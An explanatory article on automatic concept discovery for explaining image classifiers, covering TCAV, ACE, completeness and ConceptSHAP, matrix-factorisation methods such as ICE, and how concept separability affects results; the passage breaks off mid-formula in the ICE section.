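# Automatic concept discovery for explaining neural networks, and how its quality depends on concept separability

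## What is a concept-based explanation, and why find the concepts automatically?

A concept-based explanation describes a neural network's behaviour in terms of patterns that a person could recognise, such as stripes, wheels or the lettering on a police van. An older kind of explanation scores the raw inputs, such as the individual pixels of a photograph. Researchers developed the concept-based approach largely on image classifiers, which are networks that take a picture and return a score for each class on a fixed list. At first, people chose the concepts and supplied examples of them. Later methods, including an early one called ACE (2019), find concepts by searching the network's internal activity for recurring patterns, so nobody has to list them in advance.

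A network computes its answer in stages, called layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called its activations. If a layer produces *m* numbers, every input corresponds to a point in an *m*-dimensional activation space, and two photographs that produce similar lists lie close together. The meanings of these numbers are learned in training rather than chosen by a designer, and a single activation is often as uninformative to a human reader as a single pixel. Concept methods therefore look across many points for a cluster, a direction or a region.

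### Pixels and concepts

The usual pixel-based explanation is a saliency map, which shows how much the score for one class would change if each pixel in a picture changed slightly. Influential pixels appear bright. Because each map covers only one picture, someone who wants to know whether ears matter for the class "cat" has to look through many maps and form an impression. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the questions people would rather ask: whether the "glass" concept mattered, whether the "paper" concept mattered, and which mattered more.

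Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured how much people learn from saliency maps. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, varying how reliable the captions were for each network. Testing each network on pictures without captions showed roughly whether it depended on the object or the text. Then 50 paid online workers looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. The workers reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were "very confident" about as often when wrong as when right.

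This result covers only two saliency methods of the time, and some later accounts describe it too broadly. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write that people in the study who saw concept scores nearly always picked correctly, but the original paper describes no such group. Kim and colleagues compared their concept scores directly with the ground truth and found that they matched closely. That is good evidence for the scores, but it doesn't show how well people interpret them.

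### The concept activation vector

These scores come from Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to find the flat boundary in activation space that best separates the striped examples from the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length one that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. Moving an activation in that direction makes the classifier score it as more striped.

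The next step is to see what such a move does to the class score. Write $a$ for an image's activation at the chosen layer, $g$ for the function by which the rest of the network turns that activation into a class score, $v$ for the CAV, and $t$ for the length of a step in the CAV's direction. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is the directional derivative

$$\text{sensitivity}=\left.\frac{d}{dt}\,g(a+tv)\right|_{t=0}=\nabla g(a)\cdot v .$$

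Suppose a layer had only two activations, the gradient at some zebra photograph were (0.3, −0.1) and the CAV were (0.8, 0.6). The derivative would be 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which this number is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{n^{+}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of images in the class and $n^{+}$ is the number of those with a positive derivative. If the derivative is positive for 43 of 50 zebra photographs, the score is 43/50 = 0.86. The size of the derivative drops out, so an image whose zebra score barely rises counts as much as one whose score leaps.

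A score of 0.86 means little on its own, because any set of photographs produces a CAV, even a set drawn at random with no theme. Getting 43 positive derivatives out of 50 is also weaker evidence than getting 43 heads in 50 coin tosses, because all 50 derivatives use the same vector. If that vector happens to align with something common to zebra photographs, nearly all the derivatives can have the same sign. If random "concepts" also tend to score around 0.8, a score of 0.86 doesn't show that stripes matter to the network.

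Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh batches of random images, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5, which would indicate no consistent effect. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras at one layer, but that result failed the test. "Striped" scored highest in every layer that passed.

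Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that the same concept in the same network may score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, purely because the analyst drew different random images. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images, and their experiments on images, tables, text and vision-language models agree. The variance of the TCAV score often doesn't shrink in this way. The score counts positive derivatives, and derivatives near zero change sign from one fit to the next, however many random images each fit uses. If 8 of the 43 zebra photographs with positive derivatives were that close to zero, a refit could lower the score to 35/50 = 0.70 without any change in the network. Averaging over *s* independent runs divides the variance by *s*, and for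 ranking concepts Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs of modest size over one large run.

Even a stable score applies to only one layer. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) derives conditions under which CAVs for the same concept are inconsistent across layers, so analyses of the same network can reach conflicting conclusions. According to Yeh and colleagues, a TCAV score also only shows whether a concept is related to the prediction. Several concepts may pass this test while the one that most affects the prediction is missing from the list.

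### What hand-picked concepts cost

The main argument for finding concepts automatically is that people may fail to choose the right ones. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ACE, makes this argument against methods like TCAV, which only test concepts that people choose. It also points out that each concept needs hand-labelled examples, that the number of possible concepts is unlimited, and that in some fields it is unclear what the candidates are.

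Labelling is probably the least of these problems. Kim and colleagues used 30 search-engine pictures per concept and got a sensible result for dumbbells, which the network had associated with arms. Ghorbani and colleagues say TCAV needs 10 to 20 examples per concept. Broden, a widely used collection of labelled visual concepts, has about 50 for a typical concept, according to Wenkmann and Garreau. Labelling that many is manageable for one concept, but it becomes a burden because there are always more concepts to test. For a police van, these could include the tyres, the logo, the windows, the blue paint and the asphalt underneath.

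A more serious problem is that people may test only the concepts they already suspect, and extra labour does not fix this. Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE, which groups pieces of images without labels and then ranks the groups by TCAV score, on an Inception-V3 network from 2015–16. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. An analyst choosing concepts by hand would very likely have started with the ball and might never have tested clothing.

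Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this worry experimentally in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on medical images and dog photographs after adding an artefact (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class only. They counted a network as "spurious" if adding the artefact to images it had put in other classes moved more than 85% of them into the artefact's class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested concepts made for them, but it missed the blur even with a concept made for it. When they tested only the ordinary clinical concepts, as someone unaware of the artefact would, they could not statistically distinguish a spurious network's scores from a normal one's.

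They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When a spurious classifier came with TCAV results, the median answer was 3 among people who had not been warned about possible artefacts and 2 among those who had. The people who saw TCAV results after a warning were the only group to reject the model, so the method worked for those who already knew what to look for.

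The study supports the criticism of hand-picked concepts more than it supports automatic discovery, because none of the methods it compared finds concepts automatically. The blur is also a problem for both approaches. An algorithm can propose concepts that nobody thought of, but if it ranks them with TCAV, as ACE does, the ranking will miss whatever TCAV fails to detect.

In a more recent paper, *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make a more modest case for automation. They discuss sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These had done badly in several comparisons. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 text-classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers built on the dictionary entries did no better than classifiers built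 on the language model's own activations. Peng and colleagues reply that in such tasks somebody has already named the concept, and simple supervised tools are good at finding named concepts. Automatic discovery is for cases where the researcher does not yet know which concepts matter, for example when looking for concepts that predict whether readers will click on a headline. The researcher may already understand a concept such as surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks.

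This is a position paper, and it acknowledges that results on known concepts have also been improving. Still, the division of labour seems right and fits what Adebayo and colleagues found. Someone with a specific suspicion is better off collecting examples and testing it, while automatic methods have the advantage when nobody can list the concepts to test.

### What a concept should be like

An algorithm that finds concepts automatically needs a standard for what counts as a concept. Ghorbani and colleagues thought the term was hard to define precisely, so they asked for three properties instead. Meaningfulness requires that an example mean something on its own and that different people give it similar meanings. A patch of zebra hide meets this requirement, but a single pixel does not. Coherency requires that examples of a concept look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts.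 Importance requires that the concept's presence be necessary for predicting the class correctly. The object itself is usually necessary, but the background colour is not.

They offered these as a starting point and did not claim the set was complete. Their wording defines importance in terms of necessity, but the TCAV score that ACE uses to rank concepts measures the effect of a small nudge towards a concept. A network might respond to a nudge towards "striped" on every zebra photograph and still recognise most zebras by their outline if the stripes were gone. Testing necessity requires removing the concept and checking whether the prediction changes.

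Half of coherency is a comparison with other concepts, so whether "wheel" is a good concept depends on what else is in the images and whether wheels can be distinguished from it.

### Two meanings of "separable"

Researchers use the word "separability" for at least two conditions, and a concept can meet either one without the other.

A concept is geometrically separable if a flat boundary in activation space can divide its activations from all the others. Similarly, a ruler laid on a table can divide copper coins from silver ones if the copper coins sit together on one side, but not if the silver coins form a ring around them, even though the two groups are easy to see. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and work out when one flat boundary is enough. CAVs rely on a flat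 boundary working reasonably well. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe extensions for concepts where it does not.

Concepts are statistically separable if they vary independently enough in the data for an algorithm to tell them apart. Suppose the light and extractor fan in a kitchen share one switch. Someone who knows the room only from using it hears a hum whenever the light is on, but can't tell which of the two is humming, however many evenings they spend there. Judging by those 50 images, jerseys and basketballs may well not be statistically separable.

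Gupta and Narayanan describe a test case, due to Goyal and colleagues, in which one of the two conditions can hold without the other. The images show red vertical lines and green horizontal lines, and the network learns to classify them by orientation. TCAV nevertheless gives colour a high score. A flat boundary may easily divide red from green, but no image in the set shows a red horizontal line, so the effect of being red can't be distinguished from the effect of being vertical. A more flexible boundary would help with the ring of coins but not with the lines, which need different data.

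The term "separability" is sometimes used even more loosely. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines a "concept separability score" between 0 and 1 that compares the activations different concepts produce in a neuron. The score is based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This is closer to the geometric sense, but it measures how much the distributions overlap, not whether a single boundary divides the concepts. Two concepts that always occur together can also have a high score.

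## How does ACE find concepts without labels?

Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) takes a trained image classifier and a set of photographs from one class, such as police vans. It cuts the photographs into pieces, groups the pieces that produce similar activations, and ranks the groups by TCAV score. It needs no labels except the class of each photograph. Ghorbani and colleagues ran it on Inception-V3 trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They picked 100 of those classes at random and produced a ranked list of concepts for each.

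### Cutting up the photographs

ACE's experiments used 50 randomly chosen training photographs from each class. SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, divided each photograph into patches. SLIC does not recognise objects, so the edge of a patch may follow the rim of a tyre or cut across the tyre. Neural networks trained to outline objects would divide the photographs more cleanly, but they need more computation, and most cannot divide the same picture at several scales.

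ACE needs several scales because a concept may be a texture, a part or a whole object. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore cut every photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. In a picture of a police van, one of the 80 small segments might contain only blue paint, while one of the 15 large ones might contain most of the front of the van. Each round of cutting covers the whole picture, so every pixel ends up in three segments. The total for one class is

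$$50\times(15+50+80)=7{,}250\ \text{segments}.$$

The network only accepts pictures of a fixed size, so ACE stretches each segment to that size, ignoring its proportions, and fills the empty space with a grey that Inception-V3 treats as zero. When ACE divides a photograph into 80 segments, each is on average about a ninth as wide as the photograph, so ACE has to enlarge them a lot. In their reply to reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, the researchers accepted that rescaling could add noise in some settings. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) proposes another way of masking pictures for this reason.

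### Grouping the pieces

Each segment goes through the network as far as a late layer called "mixed_8", where it becomes a point in activation space. ACE uses the distance between two points as a measure of how different the two segments look. If the layer produces the lists $a$ and $b$ for two segments, each with $m$ numbers, the distance is

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

Ghorbani and colleagues say that ACE depends above all on this measure being reliable. Earlier research had found that distances in the final layers of such networks were a good guide to how similar pictures look to people. The choice of layer still matters, because earlier layers are better at matching textures and colours and later ones at matching objects. The researchers tried several layers and chose "mixed_8" as the best compromise.

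ACE groups the segments using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, set to produce 25 clusters. K-means starts with 25 centres, assigns every segment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It returns 25 clusters whether the photographs contain 8 recurring patterns or 60. It also favours compact groups, so it would tend to break the earlier ring of silver coins into arcs.

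The researchers tried affinity propagation and DBSCAN as alternatives to k-means. Affinity propagation determines the number of clusters automatically. It typically returned between 30 and 70, some of which then had to be merged. DBSCAN groups densely packed points. The researchers report that k-means with 25 clusters gave the best results, but they don't say how they judged this.

K-means assigns every segment to a cluster, so each cluster includes some segments that don't belong there. ACE therefore keeps only the 40 segments nearest each centre. With 25 clusters, at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments (about 14%) can end up in a concept. An average cluster starts with 290 segments, but people see only the 40 most typical ones, which makes the cluster look more uniform than it is.

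### Which clusters survive

ACE also discards whole clusters. If one photograph shows a police van parked by a lawn, the lawn may produce dozens of nearly identical segments. These will cluster tightly, but they reveal nothing about police vans in general. Asphalt, on the other hand, appears in almost every photograph of the class. With 50 photographs, a cluster stays if it meets any one of these conditions:

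- its segments come from more than half of the photographs, which means at least 26;
- its segments come from more than a quarter of the photographs, which means at least 13, and there are more than 50 segments;
- it has more than 100 segments.

Here is how the conditions would apply to four invented clusters.

| Cluster | Photographs | Segments | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Tyres | 38 | 310 | Kept, because it appears in more than half of the photographs |
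| Blue stripes | 18 | 70 | Kept, because it appears in more than a quarter and has over 50 segments |
| Traffic cones | 15 | 35 | Dropped, because it has too few segments |
| Cobblestones | 4 | 130 | Passes on size alone |

According to the paper's appendix, ACE removes clusters that come from only "one or a few" photographs. The appendix doesn't give an exact number or explain what happens when such a cluster is also very large, as with the cobblestones.

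The order of the steps is also a problem. The appendix describes trimming each cluster to 40 segments before it describes the filters. In that order, no cluster could have more than 50 segments, let alone 100, and only the first condition would have any effect. The size conditions make sense only if they refer to the clusters before trimming. But the average cluster has 290 segments at that point and passes easily, so the filters probably remove only unusually small clusters.

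A later use of ACE fits this reading. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built *ConceptExplainer*, an interactive tool based on ACE, and ran it on 143 ImageNet classes with 10 clusters per class. They obtained 1,211 of a possible 1,430 concepts (85%). This is only a rough check, because their clusters were larger to begin with and their tool also filters concepts by testing their TCAV scores.

The filters tend to remove rare patterns. Suppose that 10% of the photographs in a class carry a photographer's watermark. About 5 of the 50 would show it, so the watermark would need more than 100 segments to be kept, which a small mark in one corner is unlikely to produce. ACE can find a pattern nobody thought to look for, as long as it is common in the class.

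The surviving clusters then replace the hand-picked examples in TCAV. *ACE*, the code Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) released with the paper, recommends comparing each cluster with more than 20 sets of random images. Its example command uses 40, far fewer than Kim and colleagues typically used.

### Whether people recognised the clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues tested coherency by asking 30 people to pick the odd one out of six images, five of which came from the same concept. After four practice questions, each person answered 15 questions on concepts from ACE and 15 on hand-labelled concepts from Broden, in mixed order. They answered correctly 99% of the time for the ACE concepts (14.9 out of 15 on average) and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled ones (14.6 out of 15). Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

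Both scores are so close to the maximum that the difference between them, about a third of a question, means little. The test was also easier for ACE than it may appear, because ACE picks examples that are close together in activation space and keeps only the closest 40. Broden groups examples by the labels people gave them, so two examples of the same concept can look quite different. ACE's high score does show that closeness in "mixed_8" matches what people see as similar, at least for the 15 concepts in the questionnaire. ACE could have returned up to 2,500 concepts across the 100 classes, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers selected those 15.

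To test meaningfulness, 30 people saw two sets of four segments, along with the photographs the segments came from, and chose the more meaningful set. One set came from a single ACE concept, and the other contained random segments from the same class. People chose the ACE concept 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Random segments are a weak baseline, though. Four pieces of tyre will look more meaningful than a mix of sky, road and door handle, even if nobody can say exactly what the four pieces have in common.

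As a harder test, the same people then had to describe the chosen set in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym of it, and 77% used one of the two most common words. (The 56% figure appears as 55% in a caption in the paper.) For one question, 19 of the 30 wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

On average, two participants gave the same answer to 5.8 of the 15 questions (39%), according to the reply to a NeurIPS reviewer who asked how similar people's answers were. The paper does not include this figure. The 39% is lower than the 56% because two people agree only if they pick the same word. In the "person" and "face" example, just under half of all pairs would agree, even with synonyms counted as the same answer.

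The researchers took the naming results as strong evidence that each set captured one coherent concept, which seems too generous. People could have written any word, so this much agreement is far from random, but "person" and "face" describe different things a network might respond to. People evidently saw that the pieces belonged together more reliably than they agreed on what the pieces were.

### Adding, removing and stitching

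None of these tests shows that the concepts matter to the network. To check this, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet validation images from the same 100 classes and segmented them as before. They assigned each segment to the concept whose examples were closest to it in activation space. They could then add concepts to a blank image in order of importance, or remove them from the full one.

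With only the five most important concepts present, the network recovered roughly 80% of its original accuracy. When the researchers removed those five and left the rest, the network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had previously got right. For comparison, they ran both tests with the concepts in random order and in reverse order.

This test comes closer than a TCAV score to measuring necessity, which is how the ACE paper defines importance. But it removes five concepts at once and pools the results of 100 classes, so it supports the list as a whole, not each concept on it. The paper doesn't report how much of each picture the five concepts covered. ACE segments pictures at three scales and the segments overlap, so removing five concepts from a photograph of a van could remove most of the van.

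In another test, they scattered examples of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image, making 100 such images for each class. For 20 classes, including zebras and ocean liners, the network assigned more than 80% of the images to the correct class. For more than half of the classes, it got above 40% right. These results are far above the rate for random guessing, which the paper gives as 0.001% but is 0.1% with 1,000 classes.

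For those 20 classes, then, the network hardly needed the parts to be arranged in any particular way. Ghorbani and colleagues connect this with other research from the time, which found that image classifiers of this kind rely heavily on texture and do surprisingly well with small local patches. They also conclude that the concepts are *sufficient* for the prediction, but this is too strong for many classes, because just under half of the classes may have scored 40% or less. It is unclear how much of the object each stitched image contained. They chose the coarsest cutting scale to capture whole objects, so some of the "parts" may have been nearly complete animals.

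### Jerseys, asphalt and carousel lights

In the stitching test, scattered pieces of jersey seemed to be enough for the network to classify an image as basketball. This appears to strengthen the finding that players' jerseys ranked above the ball. Nearly all the training images that the researchers inspected contained jerseys, so a network could do well on ImageNet by relying on them and still fail on a photograph of a ball in an empty driveway, though the researchers didn't test this.

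Asphalt is in nearly every picture of a police van, much as jerseys are in nearly every picture of basketball, and ACE found it as a concept. But the "Police" lettering was important for the prediction and asphalt was not, probably because ImageNet has many other classes of vehicle that also stand on asphalt, so the road does little to distinguish a police van from an ambulance. Jerseys are much rarer outside pictures of sport. ACE's clustering step only uses photographs from one class, so this distinction has to come from the TCAV step, which uses the network's score for that class. The network learned that score by comparing all 1,000 classes.

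ACE can also rank the parts of structurally complex objects. In the carousel class, it returned lights, poles and seats as separate concepts, and ranked the lights as more important than the seats.

### Incoherent clusters and three oceans

The researchers could not make sense of some clusters. They list poor image segmentation, poor clustering and a poor measure of similarity as possible causes, and add that two things may be similar to the network but not to a person. But they report that such clusters were rare and that none ranked among the five most important concepts in any of the 100 classes. Incoherent clusters had low TCAV scores or none at all.

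This is reassuring about the concepts at the top of the list, if one accepts the researchers' own judgement of what was coherent, but important concepts may still be missing. A low score can mean either that a concept doesn't matter or that ACE assembled it badly. Suppose k-means put headlights and door handles in the same cluster, and headlights mattered a great deal to the network. The CAV for this mixed cluster would point somewhere between the two, and its score might be low or fail the significance test. An analyst would see a meaningless cluster near the bottom of the list and ignore it, without learning that headlights were important.

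The defence may not carry over to other settings either. Huang and colleagues give an example from their tool in which many of the concepts for the class "tiger cat" looked random or incomprehensible. They conclude that the network, GoogLeNet, had not learned a sensible representation of a tiger cat. But they also found 11 pictures labelled "tiger cat" that appeared to show tigers, so some of the confusion was already in the photographs. And if a class has only 10 clusters, the top five are half of everything ACE found, so far fewer incoherent clusters can fall outside the top five.

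ACE can also return several concepts where a person would see one. For one class, it found three kinds of ocean surface (wavy, calm and shiny) and gave all three similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether they should be merged into one "ocean" concept. K-means may have split the ocean because it had to produce 25 clusters from pictures that contained little besides ships, sky and water.

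A reviewer of the paper by Ghorbani and colleagues had pointed out the difficulty behind this example, which is that coherency requires a concept's examples to look alike, but most everyday concepts cover things that look different. A racing car and a hearse, for instance, are both cars but look very different. An algorithm that groups pieces by appearance will tend to split such concepts. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether the network depends on water would prefer a single ocean concept, but three would be more useful for investigating why it fails in calm weather.

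### What the analyst still chooses

With ACE, people don't have to collect examples of each concept, but they still have to decide how to run it. Huang and colleagues made several of these decisions differently from the original ACE, and their tool lets users change the settings.

| Choice | Ghorbani and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 50 per class | 50 per class |
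| Segmenter | SLIC, with 15, 50 and 80 segments | SLIC, with 15, 50 and 80 segments |
| Network and layer | Inception-V3, "mixed_8" | GoogLeNet, "mixed4c" |
| Clusters per class | 25 | 10 |
| Names | The researchers' own reading | Notes added by the user |

ACE can only find patterns that appear in the photographs chosen for it. When a reviewer asked why 50 photographs were enough, the researchers answered that TCAV needs only a few examples per concept and that concepts in ImageNet classes probably occur often. Both points are reasonable for ImageNet, where the pictures are already sorted by main subject, but a more varied collection might need many more.

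Ghorbani and colleagues suggest tuning the cutting scales separately for each class, because a nature scene may contain fewer concepts than a city scene. That would probably produce better clusters, but it would also give the analyst more chances to keep adjusting until the concepts looked right.

People name the concepts after ACE has finished. For basketball, ACE outputs a set of image pieces with a score. The researchers supplied the word "jersey", and they describe the names in their figures as their own subjective interpretation. Another person might have named the same pieces "player" or "torso". The score would be the same, but the explanation would suggest that the network responds to people rather than clothing.

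An early draft of the paper claimed that ACE removed the need for human involvement. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that if the segmenter produces garbage, nobody can use the concepts to debug a network. The researchers agreed that their goal was "augmenting (and not replacing)" human experts and promised to delete the sentence. The revised paper still describes ACE as working "without the need for human supervision". This is fair if it refers to labelling examples, but not if it refers to the choices in the table.

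ACE can't find some concepts under any settings, because it can only find patterns that fit inside an image segment. *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, which applies ACE to microscope images of tissue, gives the number of dividing cells as an example of an important concept in that field. A segment can show a dividing cell, but not that the whole slide has unusually many. The paper also warns that concepts extracted automatically from such images may not be intuitive, meaningful or coherent.

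In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers proposed making ACE less dependent on segmenting images by replacing the clustering with dictionary learning, which describes each activation as a mixture of several learned patterns. K-means has to put a segment showing a tyre on wet asphalt into a single cluster, whereas a dictionary could record it as part "tyre" and part "asphalt".

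## What methods have followed ACE, and how do they differ?

Most of ACE's successors describe an activation as several patterns added together in different amounts. To see what these methods have in common, put the activations in a table $A$, with one row per image patch and one column for each number the layer produces. The aim is to find a short list of patterns $V$ and a table of amounts $U$ that give back something close to $A$ when multiplied:

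$$A\approx UV,\qquad \text{with } U \text{ and } V \text{ chosen to minimise } \|A-UV\|_F^2 .$$

The expression on the right is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. With $n$ patches, $p$ numbers per patch and $k$ patterns, $U$ has $n$ rows and $k$ columns, and $V$ has $k$ rows and $p$ columns. Each row of $V$ is a direction in activation space, so it can be used as a CAV without labelled examples.

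*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that ACE and several later methods solve this problem, but under different restrictions.

| Technique | Restriction | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each patch uses exactly one pattern, in an amount of 1 | ACE |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Patterns are at right angles to each other, and numbers can be negative | Tested as an alternative in ICE |
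| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Neither amounts nor patterns can be negative | ICE, CRAFT |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network calculates the amounts, and only a few can differ from zero | Much recent work on language models |

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends this view to concept bottleneck models, which are networks built to predict through a layer of concepts. These models also describe an input by non-negative amounts of directions, but the directions come from human labels.

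### One example with three patches

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, one that is high for stripes and one that is high for grass. A patch of zebra hide gives (4, 0), a patch of lawn gives (0, 4), and a patch showing some of each gives (2, 2).

With two clusters, k-means has to group the mixed patch with one of the others. If it joins the lawn, the centre of that cluster moves to (1, 3), which matches neither patch, and the total squared error is 4. Joining the zebra hide gives the same error, so the outcome depends on where the centres start. Either way, the clusters don't show that the mixed patch contains both lawn and zebra hide.

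PCA starts by subtracting the average patch, which is (2, 2). That leaves (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (0, 0), which all lie on one line, so a single axis in the direction (1, −1) reproduces the three patches perfectly. This axis means "stripes rather than grass". The mixed patch scores 0 on it, but so would a patch of sky with no stripes and no grass.

NMF can't use that axis because it contains a negative number. With two patterns, it finds (4, 0) and (0, 4) and describes the mixed patch as half of each, with no error. Without the pure patches, other pairs of patterns could fit just as well.

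A sparse autoencoder could give the same answer as NMF. If it had three dictionary entries and could use only one per patch, it could instead give the mixture its own entry, "striped grass".

Fel and colleagues also point out that PCA looks for differences between patches, so it may miss a dog's head if every dog photograph shows one. Its reconstructions can contain negative activations too, which many networks never produce. However, no other method can reconstruct the table more accurately with the same number of patterns.

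Fel and colleagues measured this trade-off on the last layer of three image classifiers, using 10 ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. On one of them, ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 with PCA, 0.57 with NMF and 0.66 with k-means. A description is shorter and easier to read when more of its amounts are zero, and the share of zeros was 0% with PCA, 44% with NMF and 95% with k-means. They conclude that NMF is a good compromise. That seems fair on these two measures, but neither shows whether the patterns match anything a person would recognise.

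### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

Concepts that reconstruct a network's activations well may not explain its predictions. ACE ranks its concepts but has no built-in measure of how much of the prediction the whole list leaves unexplained. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposes such a measure, called completeness.

To calculate it, they score each part of an input by how closely its activation matches each concept vector, and set low scores to zero. They then train a small network to turn these scores back into activations, pass the result through the rest of the original network, and check how often the answer is right. If $a_c$ is the best accuracy they can get this way, $a_f$ is the original network's accuracy and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness is

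$$\eta=\frac{a_c-a_r}{a_f-a_r}.$$

In one of their experiments, a network classified film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9, where guessing would give 0.5. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, so predictions from the concept scores alone had an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.89. Completeness is based on the number of correct labels rather than agreement with the original network, so these predictions can differ from the network's on particular reviews even when completeness is high.

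A concept that is useless on its own can still be essential to a set. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts are present. Someone who knows whether each concept except one is present can only guess the answer, so the completeness is 0, and adding the last concept raises it to 1. They argue that a TCAV score might miss such concepts, because it measures only the effect of a small step in one direction.

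Their discovery method searches for concept vectors that make completeness high. It also rewards each vector for being close to the patches that match it best and penalises vectors for resembling each other, which is meant to keep the concepts coherent.

They tested the method on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Participants looked at the patches closest to each discovered concept and named the shape the patches had in common. Participants identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with an average of 3.9 with PCA, 3.75 with k-means and 3.0 with a version of ACE that used square patches. Only eight people judged each method. The images also suited discovery unusually well, because each shape appeared independently of the others with a probability of 50%, which made the shapes statistically separable by design.

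Unlike ACE, the method searches all classes at once, so classes can share a concept. In photographs of 50 kinds of animal, it found a grass-texture concept that was important for the squirrel, rabbit and bobcat classes.

To divide the credit among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues introduced ConceptSHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory. Suppose that jerseys alone give a completeness of 0.6 for basketball, balls alone give 0.5, and both together give 0.8. Jerseys add 0.6 if they come first and 0.3 if they come second, so their score is the average, 0.45. Balls add 0.5 or 0.2, which averages 0.35. The two scores add up to 0.8. For a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, the score of concept $c_i$ is

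$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{c_i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[\eta(S\cup\{c_i\})-\eta(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over every possible selection of the other concepts. An exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. The animal experiment ended with 53 concepts, which have about nine quadrillion subsets.

ConceptSHAP can rank concepts differently from a test that changes the input. In the film reviews, one concept contained blunt phrases with words like "worst" and "awful", and another contained milder complaints with words like "not" and "too". Adding five blunt phrases to each review lowered the model's average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding five mild ones lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the mild concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 compared with 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the mild concept helps explain weakly negative reviews, which the blunt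 one can't. The four published scores add up to 0.90, but by definition their sum should equal the completeness, 0.97.

The analyst still has to choose the layer, the number of concepts, the cut-off for low scores and the weight of the two coherence terms. In the animal experiment, the researchers asked for 70 concepts and then removed 17 near-duplicates.

### ICE: running the explanation backwards

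ACE discards most of its segments and records only which cluster each remaining segment belongs to, so it is hard to work back from an ACE explanation to the prediction. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduces ICE, a method designed to make this possible.

ICE uses whole photographs rather than cut-out pieces. The last layers of many image classifiers produce a grid of activations, with one list of numbers for each region of the picture. ICE collects these lists from the images of one class, makes each list a row of $A$, and applies NMF. Multiplying the amounts by the patterns then gives an approximate grid, which the rest of the network can process as usual.

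In many classifiers, all that remains after this layer is to average the grid and multiply the result by a list of class weights $w$. The class score then splits into one contribution per concept:

$$\text{class score}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bar u_i\,(v_i\cdot w)+\text{leftover}+b,$$

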